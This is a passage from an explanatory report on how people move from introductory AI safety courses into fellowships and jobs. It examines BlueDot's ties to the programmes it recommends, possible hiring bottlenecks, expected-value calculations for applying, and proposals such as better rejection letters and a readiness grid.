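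### BlueDot's ties to the programmes

The lack of good evidence makes a recommendation from BlueDot more influential, and BlueDot is close to several of the programmes. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, is a MATS mentor. Erwan offers fellows at least two half-hour meetings a week and could work with them daily if they came to BlueDot's office, according to MATS's *BlueDot Impact (Dewi Erwan)*. Erwan also interviewed Kidd for BlueDot's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a podcast episode that presents MATS as one of the most ambitious programmes in the field. Kidd co-founded and is on the board of the London office that BlueDot, ARENA and LASR Labs have shared.

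These ties may make it harder for BlueDot's staff to criticise programmes run by people they know. BlueDot could also benefit directly if it counts a fellowship as an impactful role, because every graduate who gets into one would then raise its 25% figure. The ties are not evidence that anyone pays BlueDot for recommendations or that the recommendations are bad, and the shared office doesn't explain the whole list, which also includes SPAR, a remote programme. A graduate who asks BlueDot for individual advice could ask which of the suggested programmes its staff work with, and why each one suits the graduate better than a programme BlueDot knows less well.

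## Where do people get stuck between a first course and a job?

BlueDot points graduates to other programmes because it thinks too few people work on AI safety, but those programmes reject most applicants. People who have looked into this disagree about what limits how many people get from a first course to full-time work. Some think the field lacks capable people. Others blame a lack of mentors, a lack of jobs for newcomers, or poor matching between people and roles. If jobs are the main shortage, training more beginners, as BlueDot does, would mostly increase competition for them.

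### Too few capable people

BlueDot considers talent the bottleneck. In October 2026, its chief executive put the number of people working full-time on making AI go well at two to three thousand. In an earlier post, BlueDot wrote that the field had to reach 100,000 people by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. The workforce would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year to grow from 3,000 to that size by the end of 2030. BlueDot offered no calculation for the target, which is better read as a view of the problem's size than as a hiring forecast.

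Some employers agree that people are scarcer than money. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said in August 2026 that METR could raise the funds it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but could not find the staff. It had 35 people and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story. A Massachusetts proposal may soon add to the demand by having independent auditors inspect AI companies' models before release, but Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff auditing bodies.

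These employers want people who can do the job now, and someone with 30 hours of coursework usually can't. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, used this to explain why organisations compete for a small pool of candidates while many bright people fail to get in. Newcomers lack training, context and contacts, and the grantmaker argued that a three-month fellowship can provide enough of all three to change a career at modest cost. The grantmaker knew these programmes well but may have been biased towards them, having started out in a fellowship and then funded them as part of the job.

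A large number of applications doesn't show how many applicants could do the job. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager reported that at least 20 people in each round looked qualified to advance, but another organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly when they tried the work.

### Too few mentors and places

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and came to a narrower diagnosis. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. They can't risk a bad hire, so they rely heavily on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. This favours people who have done a fellowship, because their mentor can vouch for them.

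MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, and as a training programme it stands to benefit from the conclusion that supervised training matters. But the study explains why an employer can be short of staff and still reject hundreds of applicants.

The fellowships themselves may not be short of mentors. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. In April 2026, a fieldbuilder (someone who works on growing the field) reviewed three years of writing on AI safety hiring and found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. The same reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 completions of technical research fellowships in 2026, about as many as BlueDot's lower estimate of the entire full-time workforce. Some people do several fellowships, so the number of individuals is smaller, but the field still cannot hire that many researchers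 every year without growing extremely fast. For researchers, the main bottleneck may come after the fellowship, when an employer needs someone to supervise the new recruit permanently.

### Too few jobs for newcomers

One experienced organiser blames a lack of money, arguing that senior jobs are scarce too, so training people faster won't help. This seems hard to reconcile with Barnes's account, or with *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, in which a member of Coefficient Giving's staff writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. But most of that money has to pass through very few advisers who find and vet projects. Another estimate puts the number of AI safety grantmakers at 30 to 60 worldwide. A well-known organisation like METR can raise money easily, while a small group with a good plan waits months for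 someone to read it and can't hire anyone in the meantime.

AI is also changing which jobs exist. MATS's interviewees said senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and research judgement to become more valuable. That judgement takes longer to learn than the skills practised in course exercises.

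There are more openings outside research, though not necessarily for beginners. Organisations struggle to hire people to run operations, manage programmes and lead teams, and the April review found far fewer training programmes for these roles. Many organisations want both senior experience and deep knowledge of AI safety. A graduate with ten years in operations already has the experience and could reasonably consider these roles before competing for a research fellowship.

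### Poor matching

Good candidates and organisations with suitable roles may also fail to find each other. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that the field has between 1,100 and a few thousand people, and says countless mid-career professionals want to join it. Two rounds of interviews in 2026 looked at why such people struggle. The second covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment.

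One of the professionals went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others were interviewed by people who knew little about their profession, or found that job titles meant something different elsewhere. Several organisations admitted that they found outside credentials hard to interpret, and some would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort, and five had started their own projects.

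The interviewers found many of these people through responses to their first article on the subject, which probably attracted people with complaints. An applicant's account also can't show that the employer made a mistake. The interviews are good evidence that time was wasted, but weaker evidence that better matching would fill many more posts.

The shortage of experienced people is the main link between these accounts. Because of it, employers have few supervisors and are wary of hiring juniors, and recruiters have little time to study unfamiliar CVs. BlueDot is therefore right that the field is short of people, but more graduates of a first course will not relieve that shortage for years unless they already have experience from elsewhere.

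### Why good courses still produce rejections

A large free course that feeds small programmes will produce many rejections even if every stage works well. Suppose 1,000 capable graduates each apply to the same five programmes, which have 200 places in total. If the selectors make no mistakes and fill every place, the programmes reject 4,800 of the 5,000 applications, and 800 capable people get no place.

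The acceptance rate is 4% per application but 20% per person. If everyone applied to ten programmes instead of five, the rate per application would fall to 2%, even though the same number of people would get in. An acceptance rate can therefore fall because people are sending more applications, while their chances of getting in somewhere stay the same. MATS's rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, but that doesn't show how much harder it became for a particular kind of applicant to get in.

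If BlueDot doubled the number of capable graduates in this example, 1,800 would miss out on a place instead of 800. The field might still gain, because the programmes could choose from a better pool, but most of the burden would fall on the extra graduates. Doubling the number of places would help more of them get into a programme, though they might still struggle to find jobs afterwards.

### Is an application worth the time?

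Pivotal puts acceptance rates at fellowships like its own at 1–5%, and tells people not to let this decide whether they apply. It has also offered applicants a calculator, which assumed a 3.5% chance for the average applicant and treated an application as a bet:

*Expected value = chance of a place × (fellowship pay + other benefits − income given up) + value of information − cost of applying*

"Other benefits" covers contacts, career prospects and any good the applicant might do. The value of information is the value of what applicants learn from writing the application and seeing the result. Pivotal set this at £10. The cost is the hours spent multiplied by what the applicant thinks an hour is worth.

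In one of Pivotal's examples, a student who values their time at £20 an hour spends four hours applying, at a cost of £80. The fellowship pays £7,500, and the student values its other benefits at £8,000. The alternative is part-time work for £3,000, so a place is worth £12,500 more. The student guesses they have only a 2% chance of getting one, which makes the expected gain £250. Adding a further £10 of benefit and subtracting the £80 leaves £180, so the student should apply.

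The second example is a professional with a 10% chance of getting a place, who would give up £16,000 in salary and values the other benefits at £10,000. A place is worth only £1,600 more to them than staying put. Three hours at £60 an hour cost £180, so applying loses £20 on average. If the application takes two hours, it gains £40. A three-hour application would also gain on average if they valued the other benefits at more than £10,200, and nobody can estimate the worth of a new career that precisely.

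It is often easier to calculate how much a place would have to be worth to justify applying. If an application takes £200 worth of someone's time and gives them £10 worth of information, the net cost is £190. With a 3.5% chance of getting a place, they break even if it is worth about £5,430 (£190 ÷ 0.035) more than whatever they would otherwise do. Someone keen to change career would easily value a place that highly.

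The longer an application takes, the more a place has to be worth to justify applying. yeedrag, the applicant whose log appeared earlier, spent 22 hours applying to MATS, while Pivotal expects its application to take two to four. At £50 an hour, those 22 hours cost £1,100, so at the 8% acceptance rate yeedrag had heard, a place would have to be worth about £13,600. That figure is somewhat too high, because yeedrag spent the last three hours on a work test that only some applicants receive, and by then yeedrag's chances were better than 8%.

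A reader of Pivotal's post objected that the average chance may be wrong for almost every applicant. If 5% of applicants have a 50% chance and the rest have a 1% chance, the average is still about 3.5%. The strong applicants break even if a place is worth £380, but the others break even only if it is worth £19,000. The reader added that someone job-hunting full-time gives up time for other applications rather than free time, and that repeated rejection is demoralising. Pivotal replied that applicants can account for this by valuing their time more highly. That works in principle, but most people will find it hard to put an hourly price on discouragement. Pivotal also benefits from having more applicants, though it gave an example of someone who should not apply.

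Applying to several programmes improves the odds, but by less than simple arithmetic suggests. If someone has an independent 5% chance at each of five programmes, the chance of five rejections is 0.95^5, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one offer. Real results are not independent, because applicants send each programme the same CV, similar answers and often the same references. In the example with two groups, a strong applicant would have a 97% chance of at least one offer from five applications, and everyone else about 5%.

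Programmes select for different things, so one rejection is weak evidence of an applicant's chances elsewhere. After several first-stage rejections, an applicant should probably lower their estimate of those chances and change something before applying again.

### Should people stop applying?

One former applicant has gone further and told people to stop applying and get to work. The writer began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mostly on applications for jobs and fellowships, then decided that this rewarded looking competent over being useful. For people who have been rejected repeatedly, expect powerful AI soon and have enough savings, the writer recommends a different approach:

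1. Choose the risk that matters most to you and up to three promising ways of reducing it.
2. Find out who is already working on them.
3. Offer those people specific help that you could give immediately, free of charge.

Supporters of volunteering argue that good volunteers become known in a small field. One supporter had put a competent volunteer in charge of an organisation, and another volunteer's work eventually led to a job at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. These are success stories, and nobody has counted the volunteers who got nothing.

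Most of the objections in the comments were about money. People with children, debts or no family support can't work unpaid for long, and one commenter had seen people made to feel uncommitted because they wouldn't leave a job or degree. Another suggested saving enough to cover at least six months more than the planned break. Several thought people should combine projects with applications, and one proposed splitting the time roughly 80/20. Someone who had applied to many programmes said the work tests had made them a better writer and some organisations had sent useful feedback. Others warned that policy work is hard to start without contacts and that a beginner could do damage.

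Like the post's writer, BlueDot prefers finished work to credentials, and its newest advice also starts from a problem. The main difference is that BlueDot asks people to risk less. Its short projects fit around a job, which makes its advice safer for a graduate with rent to pay. The two disagree less than the slogan suggests, because neither would discourage people who have good reason to expect an offer.

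### Does recruitment run ahead of the openings?

On 22 May 2026 BlueDot held an online panel for people hoping to work in operations, programme management and similar roles. The event page, BlueDot's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, listed open roles and how to break into the field as topics. Many of those attending were mid-career professionals, and some had just been rejected by the Generator Residency, a new programme for generalists. Attendees grew frustrated in the chat and asked why the field was so selective if it was so short of people.

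An organiser of the AI safety group at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up their complaint in June. The panellists had advised people to publish useful work and show that they took the risks seriously. The organiser thought this advice was reasonable for beating other applicants but did not explain why there were so few places. A friend of the organiser spent over two hours applying for the group's own introductory course, was rejected, and went into ordinary machine-learning work. The organiser had entered the field with help from older students and wanted programmes to offer more of that support.

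A reply raised the more serious worry that, as introductory programmes multiply, people who know frontier research only second-hand end up running them, and graduates may find that the easiest paid work is recruiting the next group. The commenter had heard this compared to pyramid selling, but disliked the phrase because it implied bad faith.

The evidence for both complaints is anecdotal. BlueDot could help test the second by publishing how many of its successful graduates work directly on AI risks and how many work on bringing in others. The contradiction that annoyed the panel's audience is easier to resolve. When BlueDot says the field needs 100,000 people, it means there is enough important work for them, but a job opening also requires money and a manager. Courses that recruit by stressing the need should state the number of openings just as prominently.

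BlueDot's current advice to start from a problem partly reflects this, since graduates can follow it without a job opening, but they still need someone to pay them.

### What could programmes do about it?

The easiest proposal to carry out is to write better rejection letters. An applicant who collected letters from more than 20 organisations found that nearly all invited people to reapply and almost half recommended BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses. The applicant suggested that organisations distinguish in their letters between people who narrowly missed a place, those who need more training, those who applied to the wrong kind of programme and those who are unlikely to succeed. ML4Good already has seven versions of its rejection letter.

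To help programmes redirect people, the collector drew up a "readiness grid" with four stages and separate columns for technical, policy and generalist work. The technical column looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Meant for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone who wants to start this week | Hackathons, ARENA's free materials |
| 1 | People who need a structured introduction | BlueDot's alignment course, ML4Good |
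| 2 | People ready for a first supervised project | SPAR, ARENA, LASR Labs, AI Safety Camp |
| 3 | People ready for competitive, usually full-time programmes | MATS, Astra, Anthropic Fellows |

The collector filled in the grid with help from the AI model Claude and calls the placements rough. One reader objected to putting SPAR and AI Safety Camp in the same box as ERA, which is full-time and paid. The same objection applies to LASR Labs. Someone rejected by LASR could sensibly try SPAR, but the grid puts both at the same level. The grid is still more useful than "apply again next time", especially for someone who started with MATS because it was the only name they knew. However, it does not create places, and sending everyone down a stage would make the easier programmes more crowded.

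A MATS fellow who had applied to seven programmes proposed that programmes share recommendation letters. A programme that liked an applicant but had no room would write down the person's strengths and weaknesses and the reason for the rejection. Other programmes could use the letter to skip the early stages of selection, which would save both sides repeated work. The fellow thought only large programmes such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic Fellows could make this normal.

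The employers MATS interviewed also wanted frank assessments from trusted mentors who had worked with someone for months. A letter based on an application form would contain much less information. It could also spread one programme's mistake to the rest, and applicants without a letter might look worse by comparison. Programmes could limit this by using letters only to move people forward and by asking applicants for permission before sharing anything.

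People with grants for independent work don't have to compete for fellowship places. BlueDot's grants for projects and career changes remove the main objection to telling people to stop applying. But grantees still need a mentor, and someone who works alone for six months may finish with no senior researcher able to vouch for them. A grant is likely to help most if the recipient first finds an experienced person who will comment on the work every week or two. This takes far less of a senior researcher's time than managing a new employee.
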